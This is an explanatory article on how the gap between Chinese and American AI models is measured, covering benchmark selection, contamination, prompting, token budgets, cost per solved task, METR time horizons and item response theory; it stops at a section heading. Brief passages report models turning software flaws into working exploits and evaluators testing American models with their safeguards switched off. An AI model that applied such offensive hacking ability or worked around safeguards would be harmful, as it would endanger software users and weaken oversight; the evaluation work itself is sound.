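# How far Chinese AI is behind the United States: expert assessments and how the gap is measured

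## What does it mean to say that China is behind the United States in AI?

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models. Comparisons between them mainly concern large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier (the highest capability any AI model has reached at a given date) since 2023 has come from the United States. Over that period, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

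Those figures concern test results, but people who say China is "behind in AI" often mean something wider. The phrase can refer to at least three claims. The first is that the best American model outscores the best Chinese model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score models. The second is that American companies are better placed to build the next, stronger model. The third is that people and firms in the United States get more out of AI than those in China do.

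A country can trail on test scores and still lead in downloads, as China did during a period when no Chinese model was the world's most capable. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. By July 2026 the Chinese share for the past year was 41%, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua, that cites Hugging Face's data.

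Downloads are only a rough guide to use. People run what they download on their own machines, so nobody has a full count of how much the models are used, and the figures leave out ChatGPT and other products that people can't download. Downloads also measure how widely Chinese models spread, not how much China uses AI. When an American company cuts its costs by using a Chinese model it has downloaded, at least part of the benefit goes to the United States.

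Prospects are harder to judge from public evidence because the next models have not been released. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) argued in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* in July 2026 that American labs had already moved on to a much larger generation of models and were withholding them from release. If so, a Chinese model that matched the released American models would have caught up only with the previous generation. Others compare how many organisations in each country could produce a strong model, and China looks better on that measure.

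### The labs

The most advanced American models come mainly from three companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia build models too. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts this short list with dozens of Chinese developers, many with unlikely origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi, and the technology group Alibaba makes Qwen. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes several models, including Seedance, one of the most capable video generators. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its language model, LongCat 2.0, entirely on Chinese chips.

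Gul concludes from this that if one or two Chinese labs stumble, others can take their place. Gul adds that China may never have a single company that beats the American leaders at everything, but different Chinese companies may pass them in different fields, as ByteDance has arguably done in video. Comparing the best Chinese language model with the best American one would miss this kind of progress. However, having many competent labs is not the same as having a frontier model, and the labs have to share the country's chips and talent.

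### Open and closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their leading models as closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Most leading Chinese labs publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model (the numbers learned in training that determine its output) and run or adapt it without the developer.

The choice between closed and open models is partly commercial. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) explains that closed models bring in subscriptions and usage fees, while openness lets Chinese labs enlist developers around the world to test and improve their work. Meinhardt and colleagues add that open release earns a lab credibility among researchers, and that each successful open model puts pressure on competitors to follow. Baidu yielded to this pressure and adopted open release in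 June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models.

Writers often use "open versus closed" as a stand-in for "China versus the US" because the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed models are mostly American. In December 2025, 22 open-weight models from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. The only other non-Chinese model among the top 25 open-weight models came from the French company Mistral.

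But how well open models represent Chinese AI depends on decisions that companies can reverse. In the first years after ChatGPT, many Chinese labs built on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, so a strong open model could well be American. The software developer Willison (2026) records in *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”* that Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May 2026 but made Qwen 3.8 Max open in July. A comparison limited to open models would have excluded Alibaba's strongest model in May and included its successor two months later.

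Release dates cause a bigger distortion, because Chinese labs now tend to sell access to a new model first and publish its parameters later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the parameters by 4 November. On 27 October, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The best models that people could download that day, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32. The gap between China and the United States was therefore 12 points, while the gap between open and closed models was 26.

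Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These averages cover different periods and different sets of models, so the difference between them does not show that China has gained three months.

### Months, points and percentages

Even with the models fixed, "how far behind" has two answers in months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier stood where the trailing model stands now. The forward-looking gap is how long the trailing side will need to reach today's frontier. Take an invented case, with May as the present:

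- Country A's best model scored 100 in January, and its newest scores 110 in May.
- Country B's best model scores 100 in May, and forecasters expect B to reach 110 the following February.

Country A was at Country B's present level four months ago, so the backward-looking gap is four months. B needs nine months to reach A's present level, so the forward-looking gap is nine months. The figures differ because B is improving more slowly than A, which gained its ten-point lead in four months. If B could match A's pace, both gaps would be four months.

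The backward-looking gap is measured from existing models, while the forward-looking gap is a forecast based on assumptions about chips, talent and the pace of research. As scaling01 notes, people who quote a gap usually mean the backward-looking one.

scaling01 worked out both for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The backward-looking gap came to between 4.4 and 5.3 months. The forward-looking gap, to the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, came to 11 months on the trend for Chinese models as a whole and 8.6 months on Moonshot's own, steeper trend. There is a catch in the longer figures. They start the clock on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and not in July. Counted from mid-July, the same forecasts put Chinese models less than eight months from that level, and Moonshot a little over five.

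To convert a gap in points or percent into months, one needs to know how fast the frontier was moving. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that it fits to many benchmarks. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. A seven-point gap is therefore six months at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one.

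The gap in points also depends on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to 46, while Claude Opus 5.5's stayed at 58. Neither model had changed, but the gap grew from three points to 12, and Kimi went from 95% of the leader's score to 79%. The newer tests were harder for Kimi in particular. Percentages have this weakness in general, because good models will look nearly equal on a benchmark that consists largely of tasks they can all do.

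Because AI is improving quickly, a small difference in scores can be a sizeable difference in time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, concluded that the distance between top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", while every gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023 has been at least four months. Both can be right, because with scores rising 14 points a year, four months is under five ECI points, which looks small beside the scores of about 160 that the best models had reached by mid-2026.

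### The releases that changed opinion

DW wrote in July 2026 that China had gone from being "up to five years behind" to trailing by a few months. None of Epoch AI's measurements since 2023 shows a gap close to five years, so part of the change was in outsiders' impression of Chinese labs, which four releases did the most to shift.

- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the model's appeal to its being free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes; it was not the best at everything.
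- April 2026: DeepSeek previewed V4, which Willison summed up as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price".
- June 2026: Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to subscribers on the 13th and published its parameters three days later. Willison judged it probably the most powerful open-weight model that works with text alone.
- July 2026: Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on the 16th and published its parameters, 2.8 trillion of them, on the 27th. It ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

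Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth by 15 September, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). A July 2026 ranking is therefore a poor guide to how models will rank at the end of the year.

At the start of December 2026, the leading American models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. Their order depends on the test. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second with about 62 points, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

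Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any Chinese model. It scored 46 points in late October, about 16 behind GPT-6.2 Astra and further behind Fable 5.2. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.4, may rival it. Z.ai compared GLM-5.4 to models three or four times its size when announcing it on 23 November, but *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) points out that the company gave no benchmark scores.

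### Why the size of the gap matters

The gap is one measure of how well American restrictions on chip sales to China work. The US government considers a lead in frontier AI critical because it expects the country with the most advanced AI to dominate militarily and economically. A small gap does not settle the argument over the restrictions, because opponents can call it proof that they failed and supporters can reply that the gap would have been even smaller without them.

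For safety policy, the relevant gap is between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first downloadable model with the same ability, because no developer can recall a model that people have already copied. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic's testers found that GLM-5.3 could take full control of a target program in 4% of trials, against 6% for Mythos Preview, according to a passage Willison quotes. The older models they mention, including GLM-5.2, never managed it. Governments and software makers therefore had about four months to prepare. Some Chinese labs have started to take precautions. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Z.ai is holding back GLM-5.4's parameters until it has finished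 what it calls "safety hardening".

Firms choosing a model weigh the gap against the price. In July 2026 a million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Fortune (2026). The cryptocurrency company Coinbase said it had halved its AI spending by moving more of its staff to Kimi and GLM, and the delivery company DoorDash was giving Kimi its "lower-level work". For jobs like these, being several months behind the frontier hardly matters. Chinese models can also lose their price advantage. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost the same per token as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index, 57 to 46. But firms still cannot run Sol on their own machines or retrain it on their own data.

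## Why can a single benchmark not show who leads?

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited a leaderboard for front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see), where Kimi had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that result alongside one from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Kimi solved about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier, while some American models solved close to 90%. Whether China appears to be ahead or far behind depends on which of these two benchmarks a reader sees.

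Models have different strengths and weaknesses, so their rankings will likely vary somewhat from test to test. The results also depend on who picked the tests, how hard they are, whether the models have seen the questions before, and how the tester ran the models.

### Who picks the tests

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

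How strong a model looks can depend on which tests its developer reports, even when the scores are accurate. CAISI (2026) re-ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score. But V4 Pro did worse on tests that DeepSeek's report had left out, including a hacking test, a software test and a set of abstract puzzles.

CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so V4 Pro's failures can't have influenced the choice. The list still isn't neutral, because it covers hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics but not office work or understanding images.

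Moonshot's list for Kimi K3 leaned the other way. scaling01 sorted the 35 benchmarks that the company published at launch:

- 12 were agentic, meaning that the model carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser.
- 12 tested vision.
- 8 tested coding.
- 3 tested reasoning and knowledge.

The list had no tests of hacking, biology, chemistry or working with very long documents. It had no serious mathematics either. The closest tests were GPQA-Diamond, MathVision (mathematics problems with pictures) and a broad exam called Humanity's Last Exam. None of the tests measured how much text a model had to generate to reach its answers.

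Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of these 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came first overall on about seven, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT 5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. Its narrow win over GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a narrow loss if two of those 19 tests had gone the other way. Twelve of the 35 are vision tests, so the score is weak evidence of which model is better in general.

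Moonshot's omissions did not all work in its favour. The longer table in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, from late July, has 45 benchmarks. One addition tests reasoning over long documents, and Kimi scores highest on it of the six models in the table. On another, the physics test CritPt, Kimi scores 23.4, behind Fable 5 at 28.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3. Moonshot also reports that Fable 5 beat Kimi by 76.9 to 72.9 on a coding test that Moonshot built. The longer table still has no advanced mathematics and no separate test of hacking or biology.

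Benchmarks also gave different results for the next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) noted in October that Moonshot's own benchmarks put it about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Days later, the revised Artificial Analysis index put it well behind Opus 5.5.

### Tests that every good model passes

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to full marks that their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that this tends to happen within one to three years. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro include both saturated and unsaturated tests. The table gives scores in percent, sorted by the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

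| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | High-school mathematics | 96 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | High-school mathematics | 97 | 100 | 92 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 | High-school mathematics | 96 | 99 | 94 | 92 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 74 | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90 | 96 | 91 | 87 |
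| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 74 | 81 | 79 | 73 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 79 | 63 | – |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 78 | 60 | 41 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 32 (estimate) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of three points on the three mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, but by an average of 35 points on the puzzles, PortBench and the hacking exercises. OTIS-AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 97% and 100% is one problem. Even GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, scores at least 90% on all three mathematics tests.

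V4 Pro also beats Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, all in mathematics or science. Someone who cited only those four results from CAISI's table could argue that DeepSeek's model had overtaken Anthropic's.

When scores are near the top of the scale, chance can put the weaker model first. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the Chinese model GLM-5.2 a score of 97.8% on SMT 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 95.0%. The standard error on the Mythos Preview score is 3.5 points, so GLM-5.2's 2.8-point lead could be due to chance. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%.

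Saturated tests show that Chinese models can now do contest mathematics, so someone who needs help with that kind of problem has little reason to prefer an American model. But these tests can't show how far apart the models are on anything harder.

### Questions the models have already seen

Developers train their models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are also published. Benchmark makers post the questions and answers so that other people can run the tests, and users copy them into papers, forums and code repositories. A model that has trained on an answer may recall it without solving the problem. Researchers call this contamination. SWE-Bench Verified is especially exposed because its 489 problems come from bug reports in 12 popular open-source projects, and the fixes are public.

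Contamination can be accidental. Even without a leak, a developer can raise a model's scores by training it heavily on tasks that resemble the test.

The usual remedy is a held-out benchmark, which its makers keep from the public. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on two of these. It built PortBench itself, and the ARC Prize Foundation supplied the other, a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen.

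PortBench also let CAISI check Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. GLM-5.2 scored about four points below the older Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and about 18 points below it on PortBench. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would a real weakness at PortBench's kind of task or PortBench's greater difficulty. To distinguish between these explanations, a tester would need bug reports that the models had not seen, of the same type and difficulty as those in SWE-Bench Verified.

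Chinese models can do well on private questions. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 1,543 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, second only to Claude Fable 5 with 1,574. The test's tasks are all private, so leaked questions can't explain that result.

When a benchmark's questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for errors, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes how Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, reviewed the benchmark in June 2026. It corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Only 12 problems are public now, so few people can find the remaining mistakes.

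Some companies may also have access to a benchmark's private problems when others don't. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to part of it. In the previous version of the hardest tier, it had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Only OpenAI has this access, so its comparison with Moonshot is not quite even. But Anthropic's models have also scored close to 90% in some cases without it, so OpenAI's access can't explain the whole gap between Kimi K3 and the American models.

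### How the tester runs the model

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. The following April, Epoch AI measured about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists other possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used better software around the model, given it more computing power per problem or tested it on a different subset of problems. An American lab's own figures, like those of Chinese labs, can therefore be higher than an independent tester's.

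Small changes to a prompt can change a model's score by more than the gap between two models. For mathematics, Z.ai recommends a prompt that tells GLM-5.2 to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI used this prompt and found that test scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 came within about two points of the best American model on each of the three mathematics tests, but without the prompt it would have looked clearly worse than all the American models in that comparison.

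Either of the two scores could be the right one to use, because the higher score better reflects what the model can do, while the lower one better reflects what a user who doesn't know about the prompt will get.

A language model only produces text, so to fix a bug or search the web it needs agent software, a program that carries out its commands and passes back the results. CAISI ran every model with the same basic agent program. Moonshot mostly ran Kimi K3 in its own program, Kimi Code. It ran American models in Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and copied many scores from other companies' leaderboards.

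CAISI's approach has the advantage that only the model changes from one run to the next, while Moonshot's reflects how people normally use a model, with software designed for it. The choice seems to have made little difference for Kimi K3. By Moonshot's figures, it scored 67.5 on the coding test DeepSWE with Kimi Code and 67.3 with a simple independent program. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, it did slightly better in Claude Code than in Kimi Code.

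**Token budgets.** Testers also limit how many tokens a model can read and write. Using a weighted count, CAISI allowed up to a million tokens on PortBench and the hacking exercises and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. A tight limit most affects models that reason at length, because they can run out of tokens before they finish. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, agent software and token budgets.

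**Hosting.** Anyone can host an open-weight model, and a mistake in the settings will make it look worse than it is. Hosts also often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve the same version to its customers. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public tests to check its setup.

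**Safeguards.** American developers block some requests about hacking and biology, or pass them to a weaker model. This affected several of Moonshot's comparisons. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, Kimi K3 scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 35, but 35% of the tasks triggered Fable's safeguards. On Agents' Last Exam, Kimi won by 28.3 to 25.7, but 40% of the tasks triggered them. Moonshot discloses this in its footnotes.

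For its test of GLM-5.2, CAISI got access to versions of the American models with these outer safeguards switched off. Its figures are therefore closer to what the models can do, while Moonshot's are closer to what a paying customer would have experienced.

### What a solved task costs

Rankings by score also leave out cost. Chinese models are usually cheaper per token, but some need many more tokens to finish a job, and failed attempts cost money too. Two invented models show how this can reverse a ranking:

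- Model A costs $10 per million tokens. It uses 50,000 tokens per attempt and solves 80% of tasks. Each attempt costs 50 cents, and each solved task about 63 cents.
- Model B costs $4 per million tokens. It uses 150,000 tokens per attempt and solves 60% of tasks. Each attempt costs 60 cents, and each solved task costs a dollar.

Model B is 60% cheaper per token and about 60% more expensive per solved task.

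Real models differ in the same way. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the models on its index in July 2026, Kimi K3 cost about as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04) and less than Claude Opus 4.8. On the office tasks in AA-Briefcase, however, Kimi K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task on average. Costs also varied among Chinese models, with DeepSeek V4 Pro costing just four cents per task on the index.

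By December, one Chinese model had become more expensive per task than a higher-scoring American one. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) gives Artificial Analysis's figures for Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which cost $5.08 per task and scored 42 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57. These costs are per task attempted, so the difference per solved task would be even larger.

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar ability and price. It counted only the tasks that both models had solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The results vary partly because DeepSeek charges more than OpenAI for new input and less for output, so which model is cheaper depends on how much a task requires it to read and write.

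### Long tasks

Many users now want AI to work alone for hours, which most benchmarks do not test. The research organisation METR tries to measure this with "time horizons". It gives models over a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. For GPT-5 it was about two hours and 17 minutes. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and models usually finish them much faster than people do.

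In 2025 METR found that DeepSeek's models from the middle of that year were about as capable on such tasks as frontier models from late 2024. There is much less evidence on newer Chinese models. METR added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in November 2025. From then until May 2026 it added eight more American models and no Chinese ones.

METR says it has limited capacity and that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. Open-weight models also take extra work, because METR has to find a host that runs them correctly and keeps no copy of its private tasks. Even with Chinese models on the list, it would be hard to compare the most capable models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

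louismegatron, in *louismegatron's shortform*, used METR's older data to argue that the gap matters less than it seems, because a cheaper Chinese model can simply try twice. If a model succeeds with probability *p* and every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would then have a 51% chance over two attempts. Two attempts were enough to match the American rival in most of the pairs the post compared, and still cost less. The main exception, according to *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, another copy of the post, was Kimi K2 Thinking against Claude Opus 4.5.

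But METR's data suggest that attempts are far from independent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task in that last third, its overall success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts 75% after two attempts. The true figure would be 58%, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails. Somebody also has to work out which attempt succeeded, and that can be slow without an automatic check.

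### Hard mathematics

Advanced mathematics was Kimi K3's clearest weakness. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest can take days. Kimi scored about 39% on the hardest tier, or roughly 16 of the 41 private problems. A score of 90% would be 37 problems. scaling01 notes that Kimi was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. But on MathVision, which Moonshot did include in its launch results, Kimi was only half a point behind Claude Fable 5.

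A model that is weak at research mathematics can still be strong at other difficult technical work. Kimi, for example, was level with Fable 5 at the frontier on KernelBench, which tests how well a model can write the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. This skill is useful to AI companies because faster code lets them run more experiments on the same chips.

Even two tests of the same skill can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Mythos Preview by 70.5% to 65.6% on CAISI's hacking exercises. On ExploitBench, where models must turn known flaws in a browser's code into working attacks, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57.2% to 40.7%. GLM-5.2 was well behind on both, with 39.3% and 21.4%, but the size of its gap depends on the test and the American model it is compared with.

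### Do test scores carry over to real work?

METR found in 2025 that AI agents did worse on "messier" tasks, which are closer to ordinary work than the tidy problems in most benchmarks. In follow-up research, the agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. A software team might still reject a program that passes every automatic test. These findings are about AI agents in general, so they are a reason to distrust high scores from either country, but they don't show which country's models drop more in performance outside benchmarks.

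Some analysts think test scores overstate the usefulness of Chinese models more than that of American ones. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* accuses Chinese labs of "benchmaxxing", or putting effort into test scores at the expense of real usefulness, but gives no data for this. GLM-5.2's poor result on PortBench fits the accusation. Kimi K3's second place on AA-Briefcase counts against it, because those tasks were private and resembled real office work. The accusation may be true of some Chinese labs and not others.

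## How are many test scores turned into a lag in months?

To turn test results into a lag, an evaluator combines each model's results into one score, then finds the date when the frontier reached that score. CAISI and Epoch AI's *Methodology* both combine the results using item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together.

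### Students and exam questions

Comparing models by their average scores is fair only if they all take the same tests. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and model B scores 60% on a hard one. We can't tell from these scores alone which model is better. But if a third model, C, scores 90% on the easy test and 30% on the hard one, then A is about as good as C, and B is better than both, even though its score is lower than A's.

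IRT makes this kind of comparison for many models and tasks at once. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and uses the simplest version of the formula:

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

- *p* is the probability that the model solves the task.
- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- δ (delta) is the task's difficulty.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

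A model whose ability (θ) equals the task's difficulty (δ) has a 50% chance of success. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the record of successes and failures. Adding the same number to every θ and every δ would leave all the predictions unchanged, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

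This is called the one-parameter form because it distinguishes tasks only by their difficulty. If two models attempt the same equally weighted tasks, the one that solves more gets the higher score, no matter which ones it solves. CAISI chose this form because it is simple and predicts results well.

The evaluator also has to decide how much each test counts. Without weights, the 489 problems in SWE-Bench Verified would count for far more than the 30 in OTIS-AIME-2025. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. The fit drew on 16 benchmarks, so its weights differed from those for the nine that V4 Pro took. With those nine alone, the single hacking test would have counted for a fifth of the total and each of the three mathematics tests for a fifteenth.

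Weighting the domains equally probably hurt V4 Pro. Hacking and abstract puzzles, where it was far behind GPT-5.5, each count as a full domain, while its near-perfect mathematics scores together count as one. Weighting all nine tests equally would have given mathematics three times as much weight as hacking and made V4 Pro look closer to the American models.

### What 460 points mean

CAISI reports ability on a scale like the one for chess ratings. It put GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 Pro at 800. In its later assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI explains that 400 points on this scale mean tenfold odds of solving a task. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 80% is odds of 4.) The comparison then works out as follows:

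- The models are 460 points apart.
- The ratio of their odds is 10 to the power of 460/400, or about 14.
- On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time, V4 Pro's odds are 4 divided by 14, or about 0.28.
- Odds of 0.28 correspond to a success rate of about 22%.

The task's difficulty cancels out of the ratio, so the formula gives GPT-5.5 fourteen times V4 Pro's odds on every task. In percentages, however, the gap depends heavily on how hard the task is:

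| GPT-5.5's chance | V4 Pro's chance | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88% | 11 |
| 80% | 22% | 58 |
| 50% | 7% | 43 |
| 10% | 1% | 9 |

This is why two models can get nearly the same scores on tests that are very easy or very hard for both, even when they differ greatly in ability.

Whole benchmarks usually show an odds ratio smaller than 14. GPT-5.5 solved 79% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and V4 Pro solved 46%, an odds ratio of just over four. The ratio is smaller partly because benchmarks include tasks that both models find easy and tasks that neither can do, which bring the models' average scores closer together. The formula may also fit some benchmarks badly.

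### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI score) and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α (alpha), sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4, the machine-learning test WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI.

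| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but it soon stops distinguishing models that are much better or much worse. Because the slopes differ, the same ECI lead changes a model's odds by different amounts on each benchmark. An eight-point lead nearly doubles the odds on WeirdML and multiplies them by more than five on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, eight points would mean tasks about three times as long.

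**Missing scores.** Epoch AI combines its own test results with scores from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. A model can be included without a score on every test, provided at least four of its scores, after normalisation, are between 10% and 90%. A developer therefore can't get a model into the index with saturated tests alone.

The Stanford AIMS Lab warns that which scores are missing from tables like this depends partly on how new a model is, and newer models tend to be more capable. Developers can also leave out their bad results. Epoch AI's own tests and the leaderboards reduce this problem because they report good and bad scores alike. An estimate is also less certain when it is based on few scores. TechInformed reports that an official estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability had an unusually wide margin of error because it relied on a single benchmark.

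Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It estimates all the other scores together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others. GPT-5.5 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points in the data behind Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026, but by 10.7 points in the data it used in September. Neither model had changed, but at 14 points a year, the 2.9-point difference equals two and a half months.

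Google DeepMind funded the research behind the index, and Google DeepMind researchers took part in it, according to a post by Ho of Epoch AI. The index ranks models from several developers, including Google's, but a model's developer is not an input to the formula.

### From a score to a date

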